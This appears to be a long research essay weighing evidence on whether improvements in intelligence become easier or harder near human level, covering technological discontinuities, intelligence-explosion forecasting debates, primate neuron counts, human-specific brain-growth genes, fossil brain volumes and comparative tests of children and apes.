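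The biological evidence is mixed. The main areas of the human cortex are in much the same places in everyone, which suggests that they are specialized. But when experimenters rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of young ferrets into the hearing pathway, the hearing area came to process visual signals. At least some parts of the brain can therefore tolerate large changes elsewhere. Stimulants also sometimes improve people's thinking, whereas a crude chemical change should almost always harm a finely tuned mind.

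The model represents AI imperfectly. Its fitness can never exceed 1, so it can't represent a slope that stays steep forever. Evolution also moves mostly between similar designs, whereas engineers can change many parts of a design at once and cross a fitness valley that would have trapped a species.

### What a single jump can establish

An example with invented numbers shows how little a forecaster can learn from one jump. Suppose a forecaster who has never heard of humans thinks the three shapes are equally likely. A lasting slope and a one-time threshold would each give a 0.9 chance of a jump like the human one, and an irregular landscape would give a 0.3 chance. Once the forecaster learns about humans, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 3/7 for the lasting slope, 3/7 for the threshold and 1/7 for the irregular landscape.

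The jump is evidence against irregularity, but it doesn't change the relative odds of the lasting slope and the one-time threshold. Studying the jump's size further wouldn't change those odds either, provided a jump of that size was expected under both shapes.

Now suppose that the chance of another jump just above the human level is 0.9 on a lasting slope, 0.1 past a one-time threshold and 0.3 in an irregular landscape. Learning about humans then raises the forecaster's estimate of the chance of such a jump by only four percentage points, from 43 to 47 per cent.

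A second jump, above the human level, would be far more informative and would raise the probability of a lasting slope from 43 to 82 per cent. Evidence about causes could help sooner. If experiments showed that individual ability accounts for little of the human advantage, a one-time threshold would become more likely and a lasting slope less likely.

### Combining several analogies

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, whose members began publishing in 2021, built a software model of the disagreements about AI risk. The model links disputed claims so that changing the probability of one changes the probabilities of others. Part of it covers how hard it is to improve AI near the level of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that matches people in every area.

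The project separates how hard improvements are near human level from how quickly they get harder beyond it. AI is unlikely to reach human level in a sudden burst if improvements near that level are hard, and an intelligence explosion is unlikely to follow if they rapidly become harder afterwards. A one-time threshold would make improvements easy at human level and harder beyond it, which can't be described by simply calling progress "fast" or "slow".

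The model also includes two possible obstacles. There may be a practical upper limit not far above the human level, or progress may have to wait for something other than intelligence, such as experiments. For example, to a brain running a million times faster than normal, every computer it used would seem a million times slower.

Five analogies feed into the estimate of difficulty:

- human evolution, including whether ability sped up without a matching increase in selection;
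- machine learning, where Hanson argues that if a few breakthroughs drove progress, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations;
- human culture, where the scientific method may have been a simple trick with enormous results;
- the history of AI, in which general methods that exploit more computing have repeatedly beaten hand-built expertise;
- the human brain, whose design must fit into a fairly small genome.

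The project combines the sources of evidence with a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the evidence from each source as if the sources were independent. Biologists might become nearly certain that hominid intelligence accelerated while remaining very unsure what that implies for AI, and an advantage of this method is that it keeps those two uncertainties separate.

But the independence assumption is hard to defend here, because evolution, culture and the brain are largely three descriptions of the same human jump. If each triples the odds that improvement is easy, starting from even odds, then treating them as independent raises the probability of easy improvement to 96 per cent. If they are really one piece of evidence, the probability should be 75 per cent.

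### The selection effect

Only a species whose cognitive capability has risen a long way can ask why it rose so far. If asking requires a large jump, every species that asks will find one in its past, whatever the shape of the landscape. On an irregular landscape, many lineages never reach a stretch where capability rises easily, so they never become able to ask the question.

One approach sets all the likelihoods in the example to 1, since an observer was certain to see a jump. Each shape then returns to a probability of one third, and the human jump is not evidence for any of them. Some philosophers instead give extra weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist. The lasting slope and the threshold each produce three times as many successful species as the irregular landscape, so their probabilities return to the original 3/7 each, and the landscape's returns to 1/7. Which rule is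 right remains disputed, but neither helps distinguish a lasting slope from a one-time threshold.

A related effect could hide how hard intelligence was to evolve. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom criticize the argument that engineers should be able to produce intelligence because blind evolution did. Observers will find that intelligent life arose on their own planet however rarely it arises elsewhere, so its existence on Earth doesn't show that it evolved easily.

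Yudkowsky illustrates the consequence with a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Every lock takes more than five hours on average, some ten and some a hundred, so almost everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the hundred-hour locks took no longer on average than the ten-hour ones, because anyone who took the average time on either kind exceeded the five-hour limit. The successful openings are spread fairly evenly across the five hours.

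If evolution had to pass several very improbable "hard" steps, they should be spread across Earth's history. With five such steps in four billion years, the chance that a given step took less than five million years is about 0.6 per cent. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans are therefore too short to plausibly contain a hard step. The same calculation gives a 6 per cent chance that a given step took less than fifty million years, which is roughly the time since our ancestors were about as clever as mice. Yudkowsky calls a hard step in that period improbable but not quite impossible.

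This answers one version of the selection worry. The last stretch, from apes to humans, probably didn't depend on luck that apes on other planets would almost never have. This doesn't show whether the next stretch, which no ancestor had to cross for us to exist, is equally easy.

### Jumps in the history of technology

Technology offers many more cases than human evolution does. AI Impacts first judged, from about five verified examples, that single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress were rare. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) reports a much larger count made later.

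The researchers looked for inventions that people thought had caused sudden progress, chose ways to measure them and gathered historical data. They expressed each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, a quantity might have stood at 600 five years ago and been rising by two a year. If a new invention takes it to 800 now, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years. They also judged whether each jump was a clear break from the earlier trend or might be noise.

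*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of 38 trends. The researchers had picked trends they suspected of jumping, so they treat this figure as a loose upper bound. Clear jumps of more than a hundred years occurred on average about once per thousand years of a trend, but accounted for about 14 per cent of all progress. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Neither of the two AI trends among the 38, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of more than ten years.

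The count also allows a direct test of whether one jump predicts another. The last column below, calculated from the AI Impacts figures, gives the share of repeat jumps expected if jumps occurred at random at the same average rate in every trend.

| Kind of jump | Trends with at least one | Of those, with two or more | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 years | 53% | 70% | 33% |
| Over 100 years | 39% | 67% | 23% |
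| Over 10 years, clear break | 42% | 25% | 25% |
| Over 100 years, clear break | 32% | 17% | 18% |

When all jumps are counted, a trend that has jumped once is more likely to jump again. Among clear jumps, repeats are about as common as chance would produce, as in an irregular landscape. Only four trends have two or more clear jumps, however, and the two halves of the table err in opposite directions. Noisy data repeatedly create false jumps in the same trends, which inflates the number of repeats among all jumps. Repeats are undercounted among clear jumps because a real jump makes the next one harder to recognize. Grace counted the Pyramid of Djoser as a clear jump in the height of buildings, but not the still taller pyramid at Meidum soon afterwards, because after Djoser nobody could say what the normal trend was.

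Grace noticed a stronger pattern in growth rates: fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record for the warmest superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. Grace writes that if the relationship is real, a jump greatly raises the chance of further fast progress, but she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

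Other jumps were followed by long periods without further progress. The Egyptians built five successively taller pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years and apparently kept its size record for four decades.

Several jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they held no transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The first flight to do so, in 1919, raised the record about fourfold. Someone could have predicted this jump from the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not from the speed of past crossings alone.

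### The dispute over the reference class

Using these figures as a forecast means treating AI as another technology on the list. Hanson argues for this kind of forecast, which psychologists call the outside view, because people who reason from the details of their own case tend to be overconfident. His own list is instead made up of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each brought faster growth, and he expects another such transition on that basis.

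Yudkowsky objects that the share of past trends that jumped is not the chance that AI will, because growth curves are not random draws. He thinks forecasters should model how a process works, since that usually determines its curve. He cites the economist Robert Lucas, who showed that a statistical regularity can break down when the conditions that produced it change. Engineers with ordinary human brains produced every trend in the AI Impacts count. Suppose computers double in speed every eighteen months while people design them. If the designers then run on those computers, the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and speed becomes infinite thirty-six months from the start. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that figure, but he thinks it absurd to expect designers a million times faster than people to still take eighteen months per doubling.

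AI Impacts replies that feedback is common and seldom becomes fast enough to dominate the world, so a forecaster needs a specific reason to expect it from AI. AI Impacts also gives a reason to expect smooth progress in the things people care about most. If a gun that fires slightly faster than 500 metres per second is worth a hundred times as much as one that fires slightly slower, manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build it, so speed may jump while value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, because explosive energy per unit of weight jumped by the equivalent of about seven thousand years of earlier progress, with no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar.

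Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for the period when AI systems do most of the research, because the minds producing the trend are then changing too. It is much weaker for the approach to human level, when people still do much of the work and past technology is a reasonable guide.

He uses a counting rule himself when he asks which AI design might set off an intelligence explosion. Researchers have often built systems that search more designs, or search them more cleverly, than any before, and none had set off an explosion when he wrote. After n such failures, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. That is under 5 per cent after twenty failures, but the same rule gives a 49 per cent chance of at least one success in the next twenty attempts.

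## How human brains differ from those of other primates

The argument from apes to machines begins with the premise that human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains. Cell counts support this for the brain's general plan, because a human brain has roughly the number of cells expected in a primate brain of its size. But it is much larger than a chimpanzee brain, and human ancestors acquired genes for building it that chimpanzees lack.

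### Counting neurons

For decades, textbooks said the human brain had 100 billion neurons, the cells that process and pass on signals. In 2007, the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior colleagues about the figure, and none of them could cite an original source, according to Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009).

By then the two had invented the isotropic fractionator, a quick way to count brain cells that is described in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*. A researcher dissolves brain tissue in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and shakes the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread. Counting the nuclei in small samples gives the total number of cells. Staining for NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, shows what share of the cells are neurons. Some kinds of neuron lack the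 protein, but they are too few to change the totals much. Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, tried two versions of the method on the visual cortex of a single chimpanzee. Both gave a total of about a billion cells, as did the older technique of counting cells in thin slices.

A team led by Azevedo (2009) applied the method to the brains of four men and found an average of 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that, with so few brains, the true average could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. In the only other full count he could find, five women aged 71 to 84 averaged 67 billion. Their brains were also lighter, and the number of neurons per gram differed by only about a tenth between the two studies. But weight did not predict the count among the women, one of whom had a 1.0-kilogram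 brain with more neurons than three others of about 1.4 kilograms.

The gap between humans and apes is much larger than this uncertainty. *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules* (Herculano-Houzel and Kaas, 2011) reports that gorillas and orangutans have brains about a third the size of human brains, with about a third as many neurons. The difference is smaller in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in much of perception, language and planning. In Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region, the Hallmark*, Herculano-Houzel gives humans 16 billion cortical neurons, gorillas and orangutans 9 billion, and chimpanzees 6 to 7 billion.

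Humans have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, but about four times the brain volume. Counting cortical neurons instead of measuring brain volume therefore makes the difference in hardware look smaller and the returns look steeper. Gorillas are hard to explain by either measure. Their cortical neuron count is about a quarter of the way from that of chimpanzees to that of humans, yet wild gorillas use tools less than chimpanzees do.

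### The primate scaling rule

Brain size is a poor guide to the number of neurons unless the animals are closely related. Within one order of mammals, such as the rodents or the primates, brain mass M and the number of neurons N roughly follow

M = a N^b

where a and b are constants for that order. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Herculano-Houzel reports an exponent b of about 1.5 for rodents and about 1.0 for primates. Ten times the neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times heavier, because the neurons themselves get bigger, but makes a primate brain only ten or eleven times heavier. Over a large range the difference becomes enormous. By the rodent rule, Azevedo's team calculated, a brain of 100 billion neurons would weigh over 45 kilograms and sit in a body of 109 tonnes. By the primate rule it would weigh 1.45 kilograms, in a body of 73 kilograms.

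Those last figures are close to the human ones, and the human brain fits the primate pattern in other ways. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it has the volumes of grey and white matter expected for its number of cortical neurons. The cortex makes up 82 per cent of the human brain's mass but contains only 19 per cent of its neurons, which is similar to the share in other mammals. Most of the other neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that the region behind the forehead, which is important for planning and abstract thought, does not have a larger share of neurons in humans than in other primates.

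These results weaken the case for the encephalization quotient, the measure of brain size relative to body size that Alexander used for his mouse, chimpanzee and human. Capuchin monkeys have a much higher quotient than gorillas but do worse on cognitive tests. The human quotient also depends on which species are used for comparison. The human brain is about three times the size expected for its body if great apes are included, but Herculano-Houzel found it within 10 per cent of the size expected from a sample of smaller primates. She suspects that great apes have unusually large bodies, not that humans have unusually large brains.

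The human brain's fit to this rule shows that natural selection did not need a new way of packing neurons into a skull. The rule does not cover how neurons are connected or what they do, so these could still differ between humans and other primates.

### Elephants, whales and ravens

Brain size alone does not explain human abilities. An elephant's brain is two to three times as heavy as a person's, and those of several whales and dolphins are four to six times as heavy. Herculano-Houzel expected neuron counts to explain why these animals lack human abilities. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, she recalls predicting that an African elephant might have as few as 3 billion neurons in its cortex and 21 billion in its cerebellum. Her group's 2014 count of one elephant found 5.6 billion in the cortex and about 250 billion in the cerebellum. The prediction was roughly right for the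 cortex but twelve times too low for the cerebellum, so a rule that holds within one group of animals can fail badly in another.

The table adds counts for apes and for ravens to these. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues made the raven counts in 2016. The total for chimpanzees is calculated from the primate rule, and the last figure for ravens is for the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex.

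| Animal | Brain mass | All neurons | Cortical neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla, orangutan | 0.5 kg | about 29 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | about 23 billion | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Raven | 0.014 kg | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

Humans rank first only in the last column. That measure also helps explain why ravens can solve problems that defeat animals with much larger brains. Ravens have about as many of these neurons as a capuchin monkey, whose brain weighs nearly four times as much. The capuchin easily outperforms the capybara, a rodent with a larger brain.

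But the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, does not fit this pattern. A count from thin slices, also published in 2014, found about 37 billion neurons in its cortex. The same technique gives 21 to 26 billion for people, so the whale has perhaps one and a half times as many. Herculano-Houzel had thought that a very large whale brain might have fewer neurons than a gorilla's. Either the whale's neurons contribute less to its intelligence, or much of its ability never leads to anything that people would count as an achievement, since even a whale as intelligent as a person could not light a fire.

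### Genes that enlarge the cortex

Differences in design would have to come from genes. Researchers have focused most on genes that exist only in the human lineage and affect how the cortex grows before birth. Cortical neurons descend from stem cells that line fluid-filled spaces in the fetal brain. These stem cells also produce basal progenitors, which sit further out and can multiply before they turn into neurons, so more basal progenitors generally mean more neurons.

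The gene *ARHGAP11B* increases the number of cortical progenitor cells. It arose about five million years ago, when a copying error duplicated part of an older gene, *ARHGAP11A*. Several teams have given it to animals that lack it. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reviews most of this work, including a ferret experiment that Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues reported in *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (2018).

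| Animal that received the gene | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Mouse embryos, briefly | More basal progenitors, and folds in half of the normally smooth brains |
| Ferret embryos, briefly | A longer period of neuron production and more neurons in the upper layers |
| Marmoset fetuses, in every cell | A larger cortex, with folds that are normally absent at that age |
| Mice, in every cell | A larger cortex in adults, and better cognitive performance |

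Chimpanzee fetuses are not available for such experiments. Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues (2022), in *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids*, instead used organoids, which are clumps of brain tissue a few millimetres across, grown from stem cells. They added ARHGAP11B to chimpanzee organoids about seven weeks old. Two days later, basal progenitors made up about 20 per cent of the treated cells' descendants, compared with about 10 per cent in untreated organoids. Blocking the gene's protein in human organoids reduced the number of dividing basal progenitors to the chimpanzee level.

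A single gene can thus account for a clear difference between human and chimpanzee tissue, at least over a few days in a dish. An organoid has no body, senses or behaviour, so the experiment cannot show how the extra cells would affect a chimpanzee.

The *NOTCH2NL* genes, another human-specific group, keep stem cells dividing for longer. Human organoids without them are smaller because their cells mature too early (*Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis*). But more stem cells do not enlarge the cortex unless they also produce more basal progenitors. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025) tested one of these genes, *NOTCH2NLB*, together with its neighbour on the chromosome, *NBPF14* (*A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*). They injected messenger RNA into single stem cells in the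 brains of mouse embryos and put the genes into chimpanzee organoids.

*NOTCH2NLB* alone increased the number of stem cells without producing more basal progenitors. *NBPF14* alone made more of the stem cells' descendants leave the inner lining. After a day, 43 per cent were still attached to it in mice with the gene, compared with 66 per cent normally. Together, the two genes increased the number of basal progenitors and maintained the supply of stem cells. The value of one genetic change therefore depended on another, as in the rougher landscapes of Kauffman's model.

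Nearly everything these experiments measured concerns the number of cells, and the way the genes were found favours the conclusion that human evolution was mostly a matter of size. Florio, Heide and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes preferentially expressed in progenitors*, found 15 human-specific genes by looking for genes especially active in the cells that produce neurons. That search could easily have missed a gene that changed how finished neurons learn.

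### Why counting genetic changes misleads

Human accelerated regions are stretches of DNA that stayed nearly the same in other animals for a very long time and then changed quickly in the human line. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, published in 2025, reports about 3,000 of them, averaging about 260 DNA letters each, which together make up less than 0.03 per cent of the genome. Some 96 per cent are outside the parts that code for proteins, and almost half may be enhancers, which control when and where a gene is active. When researchers put the human version of one region, HARE5, into mice, the neural stem cells divided more and the cortex grew larger.

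The location of accelerated regions also suggests that they affect brain size. *3D epigenome of glial cell types in developing human cortex*, published in September 2026, reports that they are especially common among the control sequences of outer radial glia, the basal progenitors that biologists think contributed most to the growth of the cortex.

The number of genetic changes between two species, though, is not a measure of how much their minds differ. *The Gliocentric Brain* reports that the duplicated gene *ARHGAP11B* gained its ability to multiply basal progenitors only after a single C was replaced by a G. That substitution would add only one to a count of changed letters, and it would not appear in a count of new genes, which would include only the earlier duplication.

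Other changes do very little. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution*, from 2026, compares the human and chimpanzee versions of two enhancers. The researchers attached each version to a gene for a glowing protein and put it into human organoids. Both human versions switched the gene on. The chimpanzee versions worked slightly less well, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Yet damaging one human-specific site in one of the enhancers clearly reduced its activity. Silencing the other enhancer in its normal place in the human genome made the gene it was thought to control only slightly less active, again within the range of chance.

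Some sequences changed quickly without natural selection favouring the change. When matching chromosomes exchange pieces, DNA repair tends to insert the letters G and C, so a new G or C can spread through a population even if it gives no advantage. *Interrogating the Regulatory Function of HAQERs during Human Cortical Development*, from December 2025, attributes part of the fast change in human control sequences to this bias, though some of those sequences still gained a function.

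In the argument from apes to machines, the genetic similarity of humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky put at 95 per cent, is therefore weak evidence that their brains work alike, and equally weak evidence that a small functional change caused the large difference in achievement.

### Slower growth and different wiring

Much of the human brain's extra size comes from continuing to grow at the fast fetal rate into early infancy. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes this to altered activity in a few regulating genes. The early stages do not differ much in speed, since chimpanzee and human organoids form layers and produce neurons on roughly the same schedule. Because much of its growth happens after birth, the human brain is exposed to other people as it grows, which may help with learning. The longer period of fast growth could therefore affect both brain size and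 what a child learns, and anatomists cannot easily separate the two effects.

A larger brain is wired differently even without any new design. In primates, the number of cortical neurons that send long fibres to distant regions grows as the total number of cortical neurons raised to the power 0.841. A human cortex has two and a half times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, so it should have only 2.2 times as many of these long-range connections. The share of neurons with such fibres therefore falls by about 14 per cent, and more of the processing has to happen locally. Someone who didn't know the scaling rule might mistake this difference for a uniquely human trait.

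Some differences in wiring may go beyond the effects of a larger brain. In 2008, James Rilling and colleagues published brain scans tracing a bundle of fibres that connects the main language areas in people. In humans, a branch of this bundle reached far into the temporal lobe, at the side of the head. That branch was much smaller or absent in chimpanzees and macaques. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* notes that other primates have counterparts of both language areas, and that these also seem to be important for communication. The clearer differences it reports are in cell types and gene activity. *Human brain evolution writ large and small* (2012) stresses that it is hard to tell which features came from enlargement alone and which are specializations for language or for understanding other minds.

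### Whether the growth was sudden

Researchers can measure brain volume from fossil skulls, but they can't count neurons. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the brain volume of the earliest hominids at around 350 millilitres, somewhat below that of today's great apes. The average for *Homo sapiens* reached 1,499 millilitres late in the Old Stone Age and has fallen slightly since. The fourfold increase took about seven million years.

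Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls to find out whether brains grew within species or in jumps when new species appeared. They split the date of each skull into the average date of its species and the skull's distance from that average. Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members, which would not be the case if brains had jumped between species and then stayed the same. Once the analysis allowed for body size, the average date of a species did not itself predict brain size. New species kept the gains that their ancestors had made, and brains and bodies grew together from one species to the next.

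Brain size also grew faster within more recent species. The growth was slow in *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in *Homo sapiens* and fastest in Neanderthals. This goes against one steady pressure throughout, and Püschel and colleagues think it fits a feedback between brains and social life, technology or language.

The analysis is weakened by missing data on body mass. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no estimate, so the researchers drew one at random from the range for the species or, where they had enough fossils, for the period and region. They repeated this a thousand times, also varying the family tree and the uncertain dates. Random values make any real link between brain and body size within a species harder to detect, so the failure to find one is weaker evidence than it seems. However, large samples of living monkeys and people show only a weak link.

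Other researchers see less continuity. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies and found that brain size grew in two periods, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million years ago almost to the present, and hardly changed for long stretches before and between them. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* links an 80 per cent increase in brain size, at the appearance of *Homo erectus*, to a time when short-lived lakes covered much of the East African Rift. If the climate did drive that increase, the larger brains need not reflect better inherited algorithms.

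The disagreement is over bursts of growth that lasted hundreds of thousands of years, and neither side's evidence requires a single lucky mutation to explain it. Gingerich estimates a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations per generation, about the same as biologists measure in wild animals today. If a standard deviation is a tenth of average brain size, changes that large, all in the same direction, would triple brain size in about 75 generations. The actual growth was thousands of times slower, so most of the changes must have cancelled out. This evidence doesn't show when the brain's algorithms changed, which could have happened abruptly while skulls grew slowly.

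### Small brains, large brains and disputed behaviour

Two species did not follow the trend. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, stood about a metre tall and had a brain of around 430 millilitres. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of between 465 and 610 millilitres and lived at the same time as Neanderthals. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits *floresiensis* with sophisticated tools and perhaps with navigation. Püschel and colleagues found that the two species made no substantial difference to their results.

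If *Homo floresiensis* made complex tools despite its small brain, brain size is a poor measure of an individual hominid's abilities. But some archaeologists have questioned whether it made the finer tools, and nobody knows whether its ancestors crossed the sea to Flores on purpose or drifted there on floating vegetation.

The claims about *naledi* are more disputed. In 2023 Lee Berger's team reported that the species had buried its dead deep in a cave and engraved the walls. Critics replied that bodies can end up in natural hollows and that nobody had dated the engravings or tied them to *naledi*. If the team is right, a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's could support behaviour that archaeologists usually associate with much larger brains. While the dispute continues, the case is weak evidence either way.

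Neanderthals had brains as large as those of modern people, and they also had *ARHGAP11B*, but they died out about 40,000 years ago without building anything like a city. Modern humans of that time had not built cities either, so although Neanderthals may have lacked some further inherited ability, the absence of cities is weak evidence for it.

### From neurons to ability and achievement

Anatomy is most useful for the first link, from resources to ability. Herculano-Houzel cites a comparison of many non-human primate species in which absolute brain size best predicted cognitive ability. Other researchers, who compared a wider range of animals, favoured the number of cortical neurons and the speed of their signals as predictors. More hardware therefore seems to bring more ability. But species also differ in their algorithms, and ranking species does not show whether doubling the neurons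 doubles ability or raises it by a tenth.

The experiment on mice with *ARHGAP11B* comes closer to a controlled test, because the researchers changed one gene and then measured both the cortex and cognition. The result is evidence that changing brain hardware can improve cognition in mice. But a better score on a mouse test has no agreed equivalent in human reasoning, and the result does not show whether returns are steep near the human level.

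The size of the increase in hardware is also uncertain enough to matter when comparing brains with AI models. A model's parameters, if they correspond to anything in a brain, are more likely to correspond to synapses, the connections between neurons, than to neurons. The little evidence available suggests that synapses are about equally dense in different species, which would give humans about four times as many as chimpanzees, in proportion to brain volume.

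Skulls provide almost no evidence of the second link, from ability to results. Tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, built a city or launched a rocket, people had brains at least as large as today's, and average brain size has since fallen slightly.

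## How much of the gap is individual ability and how much is shared knowledge

Human brains reached their modern size long before people built cities and rockets, so these achievements must owe a great deal to something that changed later, most likely knowledge that people passed on and added to. The more of the human advantage over chimpanzees comes from this shared knowledge, the less that advantage supports steep returns to a better brain. Psychologists have tried to measure the difference in individual ability by testing apes alongside very young children, who have not yet absorbed much of their society's shared knowledge.

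### Children and apes on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward while its container moved, or choosing a tool that would work. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution the experimenter had just shown.

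If people simply have greater general intelligence, the children should have done better on all the tasks. The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that people inherit a special talent for learning from others, so it predicted that the children would be ahead only on the social tasks.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
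| Reaching a reward with a stick (one trial) | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Average of the other three tasks on causes | 80% | 63% | 61% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution (three trials) | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' aims and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The totals fit the cultural theory, but they depend heavily on a few trials. Without the single stick trial, the children lead the chimpanzees on the physical tasks by 73 to 67 per cent. The three copying trials account for about two-thirds of the gap in the social total. Participants could also succeed by guessing on most of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones, which raises low physical scores and makes the differences between them look smaller. Herrmann and colleagues concede that the children were better at inferring hidden causes, for instance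 from the noise a reward made inside a container. The distinctively human ability may therefore be a grasp of unseen causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case.

de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the apes had to learn from members of another species. The children also had a parent beside them and heard spoken instructions. Herrmann and colleagues replied that only the first of these complaints could explain why the apes fell behind on social tasks and not on physical ones. They had chosen social tasks on which, where earlier studies existed, apes did about as well with human partners as with ape partners. The children turned out to be shyer than the apes, and shyness did not predict anyone's social score. The reply also plays down the most striking number in the study. Apes learn from others well enough,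 it says, but often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, whereas children copy the exact method. The apes' 10 per cent may therefore partly reflect a preference.

Upbringing is harder to rule out. The children had seen people point every day of their lives, and most of the apes had not. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, return to an earlier experiment in which children beat apes at using a pointing gesture to find hidden objects. Two of the eight apes had grown up among people, and they did about as well as the children. Tomasello and Call (2008), answering similar criticism, argue that there is no evidence that captive apes are less able than wild ones, and that apes raised by humans may be more able. They are defending the use of captive apes, but they also concede that experience changes the scores.

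Leavens and colleagues add that the children were two years old and the apes between three and twenty-one. To avoid this age mismatch, Wobber and colleagues (2014) gave 14 tasks to children, chimpanzees and bonobos of similar ages. At two, the children and the apes did about equally well on the physical tasks. By four, the children were ahead on those too, while the apes had hardly improved. The 2007 study therefore found a tie because it tested children at an age when the two species are about level. The tie doesn't show whether the children later pulled ahead because their brains were developing differently or because they had spent two more years learning from adults.

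Later results from other animals cast doubt on whether a tie on these tests shows equal ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons scored largely like the great apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reported a similar result for ravens, whose brains weigh about 14 grams. If the battery doesn't distinguish a raven from a chimpanzee, it may also miss real differences between a chimpanzee and a child.

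Tool use gives a more natural comparison. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* reports on children between two and three and a half who were given 12 problems modelled on those that wild apes solve with tools. Without being shown how, the children invented the right kind of tool use for 11 of the 12. Few children solved the problems that few wild apes solve. This suggests that a small child working alone invents roughly the same tool use as an ape.

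Practice seems to explain why a chimpanzee outperformed university students in a famous memory experiment. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa flashed five numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second, covered them with white squares, and had their subjects touch the squares in numerical order. The young chimpanzee Ayumu was right about 80 per cent of the time, and the students about 40 per cent. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, concludes from this that chimpanzees have better working memory than people. But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that people reached his accuracy once they had practised too, and in 2010 Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two trained students had surpassed it.

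### Learning what others have discovered

Cumulative culture requires someone to improve on what they copied and others to adopt the improvement. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) tested this with groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four. Each group received a puzzle box that opened in three stages. Each stage depended on the one before and brought a better reward.

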